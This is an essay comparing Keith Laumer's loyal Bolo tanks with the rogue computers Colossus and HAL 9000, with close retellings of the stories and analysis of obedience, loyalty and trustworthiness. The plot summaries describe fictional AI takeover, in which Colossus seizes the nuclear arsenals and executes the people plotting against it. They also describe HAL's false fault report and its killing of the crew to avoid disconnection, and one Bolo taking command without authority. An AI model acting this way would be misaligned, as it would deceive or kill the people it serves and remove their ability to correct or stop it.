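# Keith Laumer's loyal Bolos compared with Colossus and HAL 9000

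## The works compared and the order in which they appeared

The Bolos are giant robot tanks in a series of science fiction stories that the American writer Keith Laumer published between 1960 and 1986. The early models follow programs, but the later ones are self-aware and belong to a military unit called the Dinochrome Brigade. They stay loyal to the humans they serve, in several stories long after those people have forgotten or abandoned them. Two other fictional machines from the 1960s became famous for turning against humans. Colossus, in a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, controls the nuclear missiles of the United States and uses them to take over the world. HAL 9000, in the 1968 film and novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, runs a spaceship and kills most of its crew.

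Laumer was born in Syracuse, New York, in 1925. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Laumer, Keith*, he served in the army from 1943 to 1945, took a degree in architecture, served in the US Air Force from 1953 to 1956, joined the Foreign Service, and returned to the Air Force as a captain in 1960. His first science fiction story, "Greylorn", appeared in the magazine *Amazing* in April 1959, about a year and a half before the first Bolo story. He wrote a great deal over the next decade, but less after a stroke in 1971. He died in January 1993. His other well-known series follows Jame Retief, an interstellar diplomat who spends much of his time working around his superiors, and a Bolo appears briefly in one of the Retief stories.

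Jones published *Colossus* in London in 1966. *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019) summarises the novel, in which the scientist Charles Forbin designs a computer that will react automatically to a nuclear attack, and an eager president has it switched on despite Forbin's misgivings. Jones wrote two sequels, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) and *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), and Joseph Sargent directed Universal Pictures' film of the first novel. The director Stanley Kubrick and the British novelist Arthur C. Clarke wrote the film *2001* together, and Clarke published a novel of the same title in the same year.

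### The works by date

| Date | Work | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| November 1960 | "Combat Unit" (Laumer) | Aliens try to use a stripped and damaged war machine as a slave; it wakes up and returns to duty. |
| September 1961 | "Courier", first printed as "The Frozen Planet" (Laumer) | Retief disables an old Bolo that stands in his way. |
| October 1963 | "The Night of the Trolls" (Laumer) | After civilisation collapses, two programmed Bolos are still guarding a ruined base. |
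| 1966 | *Colossus*, novel (Jones) | An American defence computer joins its Soviet counterpart and rules the world. |
| January 1967 | "The Last Command" (Laumer) | A buried Bolo wakes long after its war and takes a nearby city for an enemy fortress. |
| April 1968 | *2001: A Space Odyssey*, film (Kubrick and Clarke) | The computer in charge of a spaceship turns on its crew. |
| 1968 | *2001: A Space Odyssey*, novel (Clarke) | Clarke's own telling of the same voyage. |
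| October 1969 | "A Relic of War" (Laumer) | A government man comes to put an end to an old Bolo that a town has made its mascot. |
| Spring 1970 | *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, film (Sargent) | The screen version of Jones's first novel. |
| March 1976 | "Field Test" (Laumer) | Doubtful commanders send the first self-aware Bolo into battle. |
| August 1976 | "A Short History of the Bolo Fighting Machines" (Laumer) | An invented history of the tanks, from the first model onwards. |
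| 1986 | *Rogue Bolo* (Laumer) | A Bolo cleverer than its masters stops deferring to them and defends humanity anyway. |

SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* dates the film to 1969, perhaps using the year of production, but audiences first saw it in 1970. TCM's *The Forbin Project* gives 4 May 1970 for the New York opening.

"Combat Unit" came out about six years before *Colossus* and more than seven before *2001*, so its faithful war machine, the first Bolo, was not a reply to Colossus or HAL. Laumer could still have been replying to something older, since artificial workers had already turned on their makers in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*

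The dates leave more room for influence on the later stories. "The Last Command" carries a cover date of January 1967, before HAL appeared and so soon after *Colossus* that Laumer would have had to read the novel and write his story quickly to be influenced by it. "A Relic of War" followed the opening of *2001* by eighteen months, so Laumer could have written it with both computers in mind, but little suggests that he did. Later commentators David Weber, in his *Introduction* to the 2010 collection *Their Finest Hour*, and Alan Brown (2016), in *Who Guards the Guards?*, discuss the Bolos' origins and meaning without mentioning HAL or Colossus.

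Fewer stories support the comparison than the fame of the series suggests. *The Compleat Bolo*, the 1990 volume that gathers Laumer's own stories, has five from the 1960s, and only three of them centre on a self-aware Bolo: "Combat Unit", "The Last Command" and "A Relic of War". The Bolo in "Courier" is an obstacle that Retief gets past. The ones in "The Night of the Trolls" run on programs, and the first that the hero meets wastes a volley on a scrap of burning paper. (The same base has missiles called Colossus, three years before Jones's novel. It is a common enough name for something large, and probably a coincidence.)

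Laumer did write about a revolt of war machines in those years, in *A Plague of Demons*, which ran in the magazine *If* in 1964. The rebels are humans whose brains aliens have cut out and built into fighting vehicles. The hero recovers his own will and leads the others against the aliens. The vehicles are not Bolos, but they are similar enough that Weber hears echoes of "Combat Unit" in the awakening scene.

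### What came later

Much of what readers now associate with the Bolos dates from 1976 or after. The essay *Bolos*, on G. W. Thomas's website, identifies the best-known phrase, "the honor of the regiment", as the last line of "Field Test", which *Analog* printed in March 1976, eight years after HAL appeared. The narrator of "Combat Unit" speaks of its brigade, not a regiment, and the only honours it mentions are the enamel crests on its turret. The tanks' long pedigree also dates from 1976. Laumer traced it from a crewed General Motors tank to the Mark XX, the first model with a mind, in "A Short History of the Bolo Fighting Machines". He wrote that history for the first Bolo collection, which Author Wars, under *Bolo*, dates to August of that year.

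The name "Bolo" came later than the machine. Weber points out that the word never occurs in "Combat Unit" (1960), where the narrator calls itself only a "Mark XXXI Combat Unit" of the Dinochrome Brigade. He believes that Laumer came up with the name for a fearsome armoured vehicle in "Courier" (1961), liked it, and then gave it to the huge thinking machine he had already invented. Laumer (1963) supports this account in *The Night of the Trolls* by introducing the sentry as a "Bolo Mark II Combat Unit", which combines the new name with the earlier label.

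Readers who first meet the stories in *The Compleat Bolo* can't see all this from their order, which roughly follows the tanks' model numbers rather than the dates of writing. "The Night of the Trolls" opens the book, "Field Test" (1976) comes before "The Last Command" (1967), and the story that started the series is sixth. Anyone reading straight through therefore learns how the first self-aware Bolo behaved in its first battle, then reaches stories Laumer wrote before he had imagined that battle.

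Laumer did not much mind whether the Bolo stories were consistent. Weber, who admires him, says he was "all over the map" about when each model appeared, how big it was and when Bolos became self-aware. The Bolo in "Courier" weighs only fifty tons, while the one in "The Night of the Trolls" is the size of a freighter, though Brown takes the two machines to date from about the same time. In "Field Test" the first self-aware Bolo is a Mark XX on a colony world. In *Rogue Bolo* the first self-directed one is a Mark XXX, which an empire builds in our own solar system. Both the date and the model number in *Rogue Bolo* conflict with "A Relic of War", in which a Mark XXV already calls itself "I" and is plainly self-aware. Brown also had the impression that Laumer kept no fixed future history and cared about the story he was writing.

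These contradictions matter for the comparison with Colossus and HAL. No single Bolo design explains why the machines stay loyal, so a claim about Bolo loyalty has to rest on a particular story. Commentators unintentionally obscure these differences. For example, the essay *Bolos* calls the narrator of "Combat Unit" a Mark XXXIII, the last and greatest model in the later histories, but in the story it is a Mark XXXI.

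### The Bolos of other writers

In 1993, the year Laumer died, Baen Books published *Honor of the Regiment*, the first anthology of Bolo stories by other authors. Three more had followed by March 1997, when Baen published *Bolos-Last Stand*, with new stories by Weber, S. M. Stirling, William R. Forstchen, William H. Keith, Linda Evans and others. Weber estimated in 2010 that other authors had already written more about the Bolos than Laumer had. Brown counted six such anthologies and seven novels by 2016.

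Because so many writers were contributing, the publisher wanted some consistency, and the later writers supplied a framework that Laumer had never worked out. Part of it concerns why Bolos obey their commanders. In Weber's "Miles to Go" (1995), the tanks carry a hidden program, nicknamed the Omega Worm, that wipes a Bolo's mind if it refuses an authorised order. Another passage in the later Baen Books fiction explains that models before the Mark XXIV had trouble telling unauthorised visitors from hostile ones, until better command circuits fixed the problem.

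Reading details such as the Omega Worm back into Laumer's stories changes the Bolo. It may then be obeying because it will die otherwise, and its loyalty becomes hard to tell from fear or plain engineering. "Combat Unit" has no such device. Its narrator, a Bolo, obeys an order to enter a sealed chamber, then traces the order and finds that it was "not a legal command". It ignores the next order because the voice is not its commander's, and later accepts a new commander because he gives an identification code. The Bolo is checking who gives the orders, and no punishment backs the check. Brown finds no counterpart in Laumer's stories as a group to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the built-in rules that forbid Asimov's robots to harm people. Laumer's humans do destroy Bolos they no longer want, but in "A Relic of War" they have to send a man to do it.

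Two of the titles are also easy to confuse. Laumer's "A Short History of the Bolo Fighting Machines" dates from 1976. "A Brief Technical History of the Bolos", which closes *Their Finest Hour*, is a later attempt to impose consistency. The name of its supposed author, Felix Hermes, is a joke about Laumer's fondness for Mercury Cougar cars.

### Loyalty, obedience and trustworthiness

Much of the comparison between the Bolos and Colossus and HAL depends on distinguishing obedience, loyalty and trustworthiness, which readers attribute to the Bolos as if they were the same thing. Obedience is doing what a recognised commander orders. Loyalty is attachment to a commander or a people that lasts without enforcement or orders. Trustworthiness is being safe to rely on, which takes sound judgment and correct information as well as loyalty.

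Laumer separated loyalty from obedience from the start. When the damaged narrator of "Combat Unit" searches the basic data from which its personality grew, it finds its commander's voice and then, as separate entries, "Loyalty. Obedience. Comradeship". Trustworthiness is not among them, and could hardly be, because it depends partly on things outside the machine, such as whether the machine's information about its situation is still true.

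An ordinary case shows how the three differ. A woman going away for a week asks her neighbour to feed her old dog and leaves him a note. He shows obedience by following the note. A hired sitter might do the same, but stop when the money ran out. Then the woman falls ill abroad and is away for two months. Nobody calls or pays the neighbour, and nobody would know if he gave up, but he shows loyalty by still coming every morning.

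Meanwhile the vet has found that the dog's kidneys are failing and that its usual food is now bad for it, but the letter saying so is lying unopened in the woman's hall. The neighbour is as loyal and as good a man as before, but every meal he puts down harms the dog, so for the moment he is not safe to rely on. If he notices that the dog is getting thinner and puts the food away despite the note, he disobeys his instructions out of loyalty, and his judgment makes up for some of what nobody told him.

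## What loyalty means in the Bolo stories and where it fails

"Combat Unit" opens with a tank obeying an order from somebody it has no reason to obey. It suspects a trap but rolls into an armoured room, and the door closes behind it. Laumer tells the whole story in the tank's voice, so the reader learns what has happened only as the tank does.

The tank has little power, most of its memory doesn't respond, and nobody answers when it calls its commander. While jointed arms and a cutting engine close in, it searches its own circuits for damage. Somebody has disconnected its main combat circuit and tampered with a section of its memory, which is blocking its link with its commander. The tank cuts that section off. When it replays the moments before it entered the room, it finds that the order to enter came from the section it cut off. An older recording shows it standing on a ramp in the rain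 among other tanks, all mutilated, with scrap metal welded on where their antennae had been. At the time, it had taken all this for normal.

The captors made the tank obey by bypassing the part that checks who is giving orders. Once the tank can check again, it ignores the next voice and sends heat along the speaker wire to burn whoever is at the microphone.

The Bolo then looks up what is left of itself in its "personality center". The basic data there includes its loyalty, obedience and comradeship, followed by pride in its work, a fear of oblivion and a note that it must not let itself be destroyed. Its wish to survive is therefore as basic as its loyalty. Its next memory, of the battle that won it a decoration, shows how it acts when the two conflict. With four of its comrades disabled, it asked to leave its assigned mission and attack an enemy battery, and the commander agreed. A little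 later it fired its main guns without asking, sure that he would understand there was no time. When heat fused its treads, it blew them off, ground forward on bare wheels and parked on top of the enemy's missile tube. It stayed there under heavy radiation, blocking the tube with its hull, until the other tanks had finished surrounding the enemy.

Back in the room, the captors drop a metal mesh over the tank and try to electrocute it. The tank needs the current, so it thrashes its treads as if in pain to make them keep the power on. As it charges, the rest of its mind comes back. It then reaches along the cable to the captors' atomic power pile and blows it up, and the explosion destroys the walls of the room. Outside, it finds fourteen of the brigade's twenty tanks and revives all but one.

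No commander is in reach, so the tank takes command itself. It calls this "an unprecedented step" and reasons that its commander will understand, as it did when it justified the shot in the old battle. The other tanks follow at once because they have worked out for themselves that somebody must act. They have no orders and could go anywhere, but they capture a power station and use it to call home. More than five hours later, and three hundred years after the brigade's last report, a new commander answers. The tank gives up its command without hesitating and is glad to be back on duty.

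### The recorded code and the dome

The tank gives up command on thin evidence. The first reply to its distress call is oddly inflected, leaves out the usual response, and asks for a position that the tank's signal had already given. The tank is suspicious enough to ask for an identification code. It receives a recording and remarks, "I am programmed to accept this". It then sends its exact position and accepts an order to hold its ground against "all assault or negotiation whatsoever", to destruction if necessary.

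As far as the reader can tell, the caller is genuine. But anyone with a copy of that recording could have won the whole brigade's willing obedience. Finding the recording would have served the alien researcher better than cutting up the tank's memory to make it obey.

The tank kept acting for its side during the hours when it had no commander and no code, so its loyalty was not just a response to a code. The code only determined which commander that loyalty went to, much as a soldier accepts a new officer whose papers are in order. If the papers are forged, the soldier is still loyal, but he is now working for someone else.

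The attack on the dome is harder to excuse. The tank needs power before it can call home, and it has sensed an enemy "population concentration" a little over 23 kilometres away. It leads the other tanks there, and they surround a dome and break it open with a frontal attack, meeting no resistance. Then they recharge at the power station. Laumer doesn't say who lived under the dome or what became of them. The tank, which narrates the story, measures its prison to the centimetre and times its transmissions to the thousandth of a second, but it never mentions the occupants, though it had considered whether the lack of defences might be a trick. It is loyal to its commander, its comrades and the human side in the war, and it finds nothing in its basic data that requires it to care about anybody else.

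### The captors' version

The same events look different from the researcher's point of view. His people are losing their mastery of their own technology. The enemy's old tanks have been rusting on a ramp for longer than anyone can remember, though his side once removed the guns and used them as wrecking machines. He sees a chance to give his side a weapon it can no longer build. He studies one tank's control centres, cuts out its memory and most of its basic circuits, and orders it into a decontamination chamber. It goes in but then stops obeying. It smashes the equipment and burns somebody at the microphone, then listens through the same microphone as a general threatens to have the researcher's head. "It should have been a docile slave," the researcher pleads. His last idea is the electric mesh, which seems to be hurting the tank. Less than two minutes after the door closed, the power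 pile explodes. The tank wakes the others, and they break into the nearest settlement and use its power to summon an army.

This is a takeover if the word means a machine gaining power over the people who were meant to direct it. The captors meant to direct the tank, but it deceived them, escaped, joined other machines and attacked a settlement. A human audience cheers because the captors had stolen it. The tank's actions also end what passed for peace. The new commander explains that the war had been at a stalemate for more than two centuries and that the brigade could now turn the tide. The tank's loyalty to the humans could not reassure the aliens, and Brown describes the awakened tank as a threat that will destroy the balance of power between the aliens and the human race.

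The rebels in *A Plague of Demons* are humans whom aliens built into war machines, and they never chose to serve. According to SF Encyclopedia, the aliens had been carrying off Earth's best fighting men for centuries, and after the revolt the hero prepares to take his message of freedom to the stars. His revolt isn't disloyal, because he never owed the aliens anything. Once awake, he wants to be free, whereas the Bolo looks for a commander and is at peace once it has one.

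A sceptic could reply that the Bolo's service is forced too, because its makers wrote loyalty into it without giving it a say. There is a real difference, though it is convenient for those makers. The surgery overrode the captured men's own lives and purposes, whereas the Bolo has no earlier self to override. Its loyalty is part of the data that it says it needs to exist as a single being, so removing the loyalty would not release a different Bolo underneath.

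### "The Last Command"

In "The Last Command" (1967), a Bolo endangers the people it exists to protect. After a war left the tank damaged and highly radioactive, its own side decided not to pay for repairs, shut it down and buried it deep underground. Long afterwards, a construction crew building a spaceport nearby wakes it. The tank is disoriented, and nobody has told it that the war is over. Still following its last order, to attack the enemy, it mistakes a city for an enemy fortress and sets off to destroy it.

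The essay *Bolos* explains that Laumer switches between the tank's account and scenes among the humans, so the reader sees that neither side understands the other. The tank believes it is carrying on alone in enemy country. The engineers see a huge machine heading for a populated area, and nothing they try stops it.

An old soldier stops it. He is a retired officer, Lieutenant James Sanders according to *Bolos*, living out a dreary old age when he hears what is happening. He knows these machines from his service, and he goes out to meet this one and takes charge of it as its commander. The city survives. He does not, because the tank is so radioactive that going near it is fatal. He knew that beforehand and went anyway, for the sake of one last duty and one last ride in a Bolo. (*Bolos* also calls the tank Denny, but this is probably a slip. Weber gives that name to the tank in "Field Test",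 after its designation, Unit DNE.)

This Bolo's loyalty is not at fault. If the city were a real enemy fortress, it would be heroic for a crippled machine, abandoned by its own army, to dig itself out and attack alone. According to Brown, Laumer's tanks have the classic military virtues of honour, camaraderie, bravery and dedication. The buried Bolo has all of them, but none would help it discover its mistake about the city.

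The Bolo needed either correct information or someone who could countermand its order. Its own people deprived the loyal machine of both when they buried it with its attack order still in force. Only an old man still remembered how to cancel the order. If the builders had broken ground after his death, the city would have had nobody to send.

Critics tend to remember the ending warmly. Brown, a retired reserve officer, finds the story more moving now than he did in his teens. He thinks it shows both that giving a machine power over life and death is dangerous and that courage can prevail. Weber reads it as a tragic example of the bond between humans and Bolos, with a commander as worthy as the tank. Both are right about the old man, but the bond that saves the city also put it in danger, because the Bolo was attacking out of faithfulness to its last commander. Courage succeeded only because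 a suitable person happened to be alive and within reach.

### Would a simpler machine be safer?

"The Night of the Trolls" (1963) has two Bolos that run on programs and have no loyalties. The hero, Jackson, a starship crewman, wakes from suspended animation to find that 78 years have passed and civilisation has collapsed. At his old base, one of them, a Mark II, is still on sentry duty, with rounds for its lighter weapons but none for its heavy guns. When a convoy approaches, the Bolo aims the heavy guns, fires them empty, puts them away and rolls off as if it had dealt with the threat.

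The second tank, a Mark III, stands at the gate of a local warlord who calls himself the Baron. He is Toby Mallon, one of Jackson's shipmates, who woke twenty years earlier and decided to strip their ship and make himself a king. Another shipmate, Don Banner, got to the tank first and set it to fire on anyone who came within fifty yards except the crew, but he left Mallon off the list of crew members. Banner is dead, but the tank still follows his order, and the bones of people who tried to approach it lie in the surrounding weeds. Mallon can't approach it either, and has spent two decades pretending to his neighbours that he controls it.

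To get past the tank, Jackson needs a plastic disc tuned to his own brainwaves. This is a much better check than the one in "Combat Unit", since a thief can't use the disc and a recording won't work. Mallon defeats it by chaining Jackson to a live cable, holding a young woman hostage and giving him one minute to climb in and clear the instruction. Jackson does so just by pressing a key marked Cancel. For a few seconds he could turn the guns on Mallon, and the tank would fire for him just as readily as it soon will for Mallon, but he holds back because the woman would die too. Mallon then drives the tank through the town, flattening whatever is in his way, until Jackson takes over the old sentry and lures Mallon into an empty missile silo.

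A machine like the Mark III can't be disloyal or object to how it is used. Once someone passes its check, it doesn't evaluate who is driving or why. The tank in "Combat Unit", by contrast, reviews an order it has already carried out and rejects the source. Because it is self-aware, it has a second chance to notice misuse.

Self-awareness helps less when the machine is honestly mistaken. The old sentry and the buried Bolo both keep fighting a war that has ended. The sentry shoots at burning paper and returns to its rounds, while the buried Bolo, which is self-aware, works out where the enemy must be and goes there. Its intelligence makes its mistake far more dangerous, but also lets an old man reason with it.

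### The fear of a Bolo running amok

By 1976 Laumer was writing about this fear directly. In the part of his invented history that SF Gateway reprints, the first Bolo to operate without a crew, the Mark XV Model M, serves for more than two centuries. During that time the generals worry that an enemy might capture one and use it, which is more or less what Mallon does. Their solution is the Mark XX, which directs itself and is, "quite incidentally", self-aware. The High Command then "professed to believe" that a Bolo without an operator might run amok.

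In this history, the engineers want a tank that a thief can't use, and the loyal mind is a by-product that nobody set out to build. The word "professed" suggests that Laumer thought the generals were looking for an excuse. But in "The Last Command," which he had published nine years earlier, an unguided Bolo heads for a city full of civilians. The generals therefore had good reason to worry about a Bolo acting without guidance, even though they were wrong to expect treachery.

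"Field Test", from the same year, puts the Mark XX into its first battle. The Concordiat, the western power in a future cold war that has become open war, is losing ground to the People's Republic and has to evacuate Cold City. Its leaders have doubts about the new tank but use it because they are desperate. Laumer tells the story through memos, letters and scraps of conversation, so the reader mostly sees people guessing about the machine. When the enemy bombards the tank with nuclear weapons, the observers are sure it will retreat to save itself. Instead it advances, breaks the enemy line and drives the attackers back. As the tank is dying from the radiation, the project manager asks why it didn't pull back, and it answers that it advanced for the honour of the regiment.

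That is a strange answer from a machine that is the first of its kind and has never fought before. The tank in "Combat Unit" had comrades and a medal to live up to. Denny can only have got its attachment from the people who made it, and they evidently didn't know it was there. Brown calls the result "a triumph of military virtues over common sense", which is both a compliment and a warning. The commanders had completely misjudged their own weapon, and they were lucky that the mistake worked in their favour. If the right move had been to withdraw, the same sense of honour would have lost them the tank for nothing.

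Weber says the Bolos meet the demands of honour, devotion and duty better than their creators do, and the stories support him on loyalty. The Bolos are less consistently obedient. The tank in "Combat Unit" fires without permission and later appoints itself commander, and Laumer clearly admires it for both. His stories give much less support to the idea that a Bolo is trustworthy. Denny wins by doing what nobody predicted, and the buried tank spares the city only because someone it will listen to is still alive to tell it that it has made a mistake.

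## How Colossus and HAL turn against people

Colossus's builders made sure that nobody could stop it the way the old officer stopped the buried Bolo. In Jones's novel, the government of a future United States gives the computer sole control of its nuclear missiles, so that it can detect and answer an attack without waiting for a human decision. Kirkus Reviews (1967) quotes the president's speech telling the world that a machine now defends the nation and the free world. The review also quotes the novel's statement that "no human being can touch Colossus" once it is running, let alone turn it off.

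The builders seal Colossus off because missiles deter an enemy only if he believes they will be launched, and human control makes that doubtful. A president may lose his nerve, or a spy may reach the controls. An enemy could also bribe or threaten anyone with the access to correct Colossus, so the builders keep everybody out. In the film, the computer lies inside the Rocky Mountains with its own reactor, surrounded by radiation that Forbin switches on himself.

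Forbin still has doubts. Dellinger recounts a scene in the novel in which a worried colleague says scientists should be forbidden to read *Frankenstein*, and Forbin answers that everyone else should be made to read it. The president does not share these worries, and USC's *Colossus*, an essay on the film from the University of Southern California, calls him "bizarrely complacent".

### Guardian and the cut line

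Colossus reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and asks for a line to it. Forbin is surprised that it has thought of this, but he agrees, because learning about Guardian seems to be part of defending the country. Guardian asks its makers for the same. The two computers start with elementary mathematics and are soon exchanging theories that no scientist on either side can follow. Each government fears that its machine is giving away secrets, so the leaders agree to cut the line.

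Both machines demand that the link between them be restored. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas, and neither will defend its own country until the link is open again. The leaders give in. In the novel, the computers then destroy both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people. In the film, Colossus stops the Soviet missile, but the American one hits an oil field and wipes out a nearby town, which the Soviet government blames on a meteorite.

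Forbin and his Soviet counterpart, called Kupri in the book and Kuprin in the film, realize that the computers need people to service the missiles, so technicians could secretly disable the warheads during routine maintenance. The machines have the Soviet scientist killed, and Colossus watches Forbin day and night. To get messages out, Forbin pretends that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress and asks for time alone with her. In the film dialogue that TCM reproduces, Colossus asks how many nights a week Forbin requires sex. Forbin first answers "Every night", then lowers the number to four after Colossus points out that it said require, not want.

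The plan fails in both versions. In the novel, Colossus notices the tampering, sets off the warhead in its silo, and has a Soviet missile destroy Los Angeles as punishment. In the film, some of the programmers first try to overload Colossus with a doctored test program, and Colossus has them executed. Colossus has also been watching the work on the missiles, which the humans thought was going well. It waits for a worldwide broadcast and then blows up two missiles in their silos, one in each country.

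Colossus uses that broadcast to announce its terms. It calls itself the voice of world control and offers "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death". People who obey will live, and the machine will solve famine, overpopulation and disease. They will lose their freedom, but Colossus considers freedom an illusion and thinks only their pride will suffer. It argues that rule by a machine is less humiliating than rule by other humans. Next, it plans to remove the inhabitants of an island, the Isle of Wight in the novel and Crete in the film, and build a bigger computer there.

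Colossus also tells Forbin that he will come to love it. The film ends with Forbin's answer, "Never!" He gives the same answer in Jones's novel, but the book then ends with the word repeated as a question, "Never?"

By this stage Colossus is no longer an American machine. USC's essay says it destroys Guardian and takes over the Soviet missiles, but in the broadcast Colossus announces that the two have become one, and SF Encyclopedia also describes them as a single entity by the end. The difference matters for loyalty, because a Colossus that had beaten Guardian might still have been fighting for its own side, however badly it treated that side afterwards. The merged machine belongs to neither side, threatens Americans and Soviets equally, and trains both countries' missiles on everybody else.

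### Is Colossus faithful to its purpose?

Many critics think Colossus does what its makers asked. The Next Reel's film podcast episode *Colossus* finds the machine frightening because it doesn't malfunction. In her *Strange Horizons* review, Cynthia C. Scott writes that its aim of guarding world peace turns out to include absolute power, because humans start wars and it can't secure peace without controlling them. The University of Sydney's *Colossus (1970)* (2022) reduces the machine's code to one imperative, to prevent war, and sums up the film as "Logical." Colossus makes a similar claim in a speech quoted in RetroZap's *Colossus*: "The object in constructing me was to prevent war. This object is attained."

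Colossus's methods also support this reading. A nuclear deterrent controls people by threatening to kill them. The builders meant the threat for the Soviet Union, but Colossus extends it to everyone who might start a war, including the builders. It justifies the deaths as any wartime government might, saying it killed thousands to save millions later.

Jones's sequels strengthen the case. In *The Fall of Colossus*, set five years later, a sect worships Colossus. Forbin and his allies disable it with help from Mars, and only then learn that it had been preparing to defend Earth against the Martians, who are now on their way. In the last book, Forbin's colleagues revive Colossus because they need its protection, and the trilogy ends with it guarding humanity until people learn to guard themselves.

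The weak point is the claim that the makers asked Colossus to prevent all war. Dellinger describes a computer built to react to a nuclear attack on one country, and the president's speech in the novel is about defending the nation and the free world, which is a much smaller task. Colossus fails at that task almost at once, since it lets a missile fly towards Texas to get its telephone line back, and in the novel it later destroys Los Angeles.

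Only Colossus judges that the line is worth fighting for, and nobody can check that judgment or countermand what follows. A defender might reply that the judgment is right, because two linked computers will never attack each other and two separate ones might, and perhaps it is. But the builders gave Colossus control of only the American missiles, not the Soviet ones, and they gave it no right to execute scientists or empty islands. SF Encyclopedia says that it "develops ambitions of its own", and USC's essay attributes to it a drive for power and self-preservation.

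Some of what Colossus does has no obvious connection with peace. In the second novel, it studies human emotion by testing whether an artist will give his life to save the *Mona Lisa*, which he does. In the third, the Martians demand half the world's oxygen, which Forbin estimates would kill a quarter of the population. Colossus decides to let them have it because it has calculated that the Sun will one day swallow Earth but not Mars, and that humans will then need Mars as a refuge. Colossus negotiates a slower, harmless arrangement only after Forbin dies wrecking the Martians' oxygen collector. It may well be faithful to humanity in the very long run, but the people alive at the time can't rely on it.

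### HAL's false report

HAL runs only one spaceship, the *Discovery*, which in the film is carrying five people to Jupiter. David Bowman and Frank Poole are awake, and the other three are in hibernation. HAL plays chess with Poole, admires Bowman's drawings, and tells a television interviewer that no computer of its type has ever made a mistake or distorted information.

The trouble with HAL starts during a conversation with Bowman. HAL asks whether he has had second thoughts about the mission, and mentions the secrecy of the preparations and rumours of something dug up on the Moon. Bowman guesses that HAL is compiling a psychological report on the crew. HAL says that it is, then breaks off to announce that the AE-35 unit, which keeps the ship's antenna pointed at Earth, will fail within 72 hours.

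Bowman brings the part in, and the two men find nothing wrong with it. HAL suggests putting it back and waiting for it to fail. Mission Control then reports that, based on results from a twin computer on Earth, HAL appears to have made a mistake. HAL blames the disagreement on human error. The men shut themselves in one of the ship's small pods, where HAL can't hear them. They agree to disconnect its higher functions if the part works, but HAL reads their lips through the window.

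When Poole goes out to replace the unit, HAL uses his own pod to attack him, and he tumbles into space with his air hose cut. Bowman takes another pod to fetch him. While Bowman is away, HAL turns off the life support of the three sleeping crew members, then refuses to let him back in. Bowman blasts himself through the vacuum into an emergency airlock without a helmet, climbs into HAL's memory centre and starts pulling out the modules. HAL admits to some poor decisions, promises to do better, and says it is afraid. Finally, it sings a song its instructor taught it.

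A recorded briefing then plays, in which an official explains that an object found on the Moon has sent a signal towards Jupiter, and that HAL was the only one on board who knew about it during the voyage. HAL was therefore keeping a secret from Bowman and Poole, but nobody in the film connects the secret with the killings.

### Clarke's two explanations

Clarke's 1968 novel connects HAL's breakdown to its secret orders. In this version the ship is going to Saturn, and Bowman is never locked outside. HAL kills the sleeping crew by opening the airlocks while Bowman is aboard trying to wake them, and Bowman survives by reaching an emergency shelter. A short chapter then describes events from HAL's point of view. Its makers designed it to report information truthfully, but its orders require it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two men it works with every day. Under the strain it begins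 to make mistakes that it can't recognise. Controllers on Earth check its performance over the radio link, which comes to feel like a guilty conscience. HAL reports the false fault in an attempt to break that link, though it would never admit this.

According to Clarke, HAL might still have coped if nobody had threatened to disconnect it. It has never slept, so it doesn't know that one can wake up again, and it believes disconnection is death. It also has orders to continue the mission alone if the crew can't. It kills to protect itself and intends to complete the mission afterwards.

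In Clarke's sequel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, examines the computer after another expedition reaches the ship. He also traces the breakdown to the order to conceal, but he puts the blame more firmly on the officials, who gave a machine designed for accuracy an instruction it could follow only by deceiving people. The conflict drove HAL to something like a psychosis. Peter Hyams's 1984 film of the book adds a kind of test, in which Chandra tells HAL truthfully that the ship will probably be destroyed if HAL does what he asks. HAL thanks him and stays at its post.

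That scene makes HAL look much more like a Bolo. But another director made it sixteen years later, and even Clarke's own account of 1968 can't settle what Kubrick's film means. Kubrick's emphasis was different when he discussed HAL with the critic Joseph Gelmis soon after the film's release. He said the computer had an acute emotional crisis because it could not accept evidence that it was fallible. SF Encyclopedia's description of HAL as "neurotic" would fit either Clarke's version or Kubrick's.

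### Which reading of the film fits best?

In the film, Mission Control and the two astronauts think HAL has malfunctioned. HAL gives Bowman other reasons when it refuses to open the doors. It says the mission is too important for him to jeopardise, and that it knows he and Poole were planning to disconnect it.

The order of events suggests that some of these explanations are incomplete. Fear of disconnection explains the killings well, since they begin only after HAL has read the men's lips, but it doesn't explain the fault report, which came before anyone had suggested disconnecting anything. Devotion to the mission doesn't explain the report either, because a computer that cared only about reaching Jupiter had no reason to invent a fault, send men outside and ruin its own reputation. A plain malfunction would explain the report, but HAL's next actions are far too well organised to be a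 string of errors. It waits until the men have separated, and it kills the sleepers when nobody is there to interfere.

Kubrick's explanation covers more of the story. HAL makes an honest mistake, is humiliated when its twin contradicts it, and then panics. This leaves the mistake unexplained, which may not matter, since even good machines break down. Clarke's explanation accounts for why the supposed fault is in the link with Earth, and why HAL announces it just after sounding Bowman out about the mission's secret. The film gives enough hints to make Clarke's version the better fit, though a viewer who hadn't read the novel could reasonably prefer Kubrick's. On either account, HAL's attachment to the mission could be sincere, since it still expresses enthusiasm for the mission while Bowman is disconnecting it.

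### The three machines compared

The Bolo column below draws on "Combat Unit" and "The Last Command".

| Question | Self-aware Bolo | Colossus | HAL 9000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it control? | Its own guns and movement; in "Combat Unit" it also leads the tanks it revives | American nuclear missiles, then Soviet ones too | One ship, including its doors, pods and life support |
| Who can countermand its orders? | A commander it recognises, if one can be found | Nobody, once it is running | The crew and Mission Control in theory; in practice someone has to remove its memory by hand |
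| What does it do when people try to stop it? | Fights its alien captors; keeps heading for the city despite the engineers, until the old officer takes command | Fires missiles, executes the plotters and punishes whole populations | Kills four of the crew and locks out the fifth |
| Whose viewpoint does the reader or viewer share? | The tank's in "Combat Unit"; the tank's and the humans' by turns in "The Last Command" | Forbin's and his colleagues' | Mostly the crew's, with some shots through HAL's eye in the film and a chapter in its mind in the novel |

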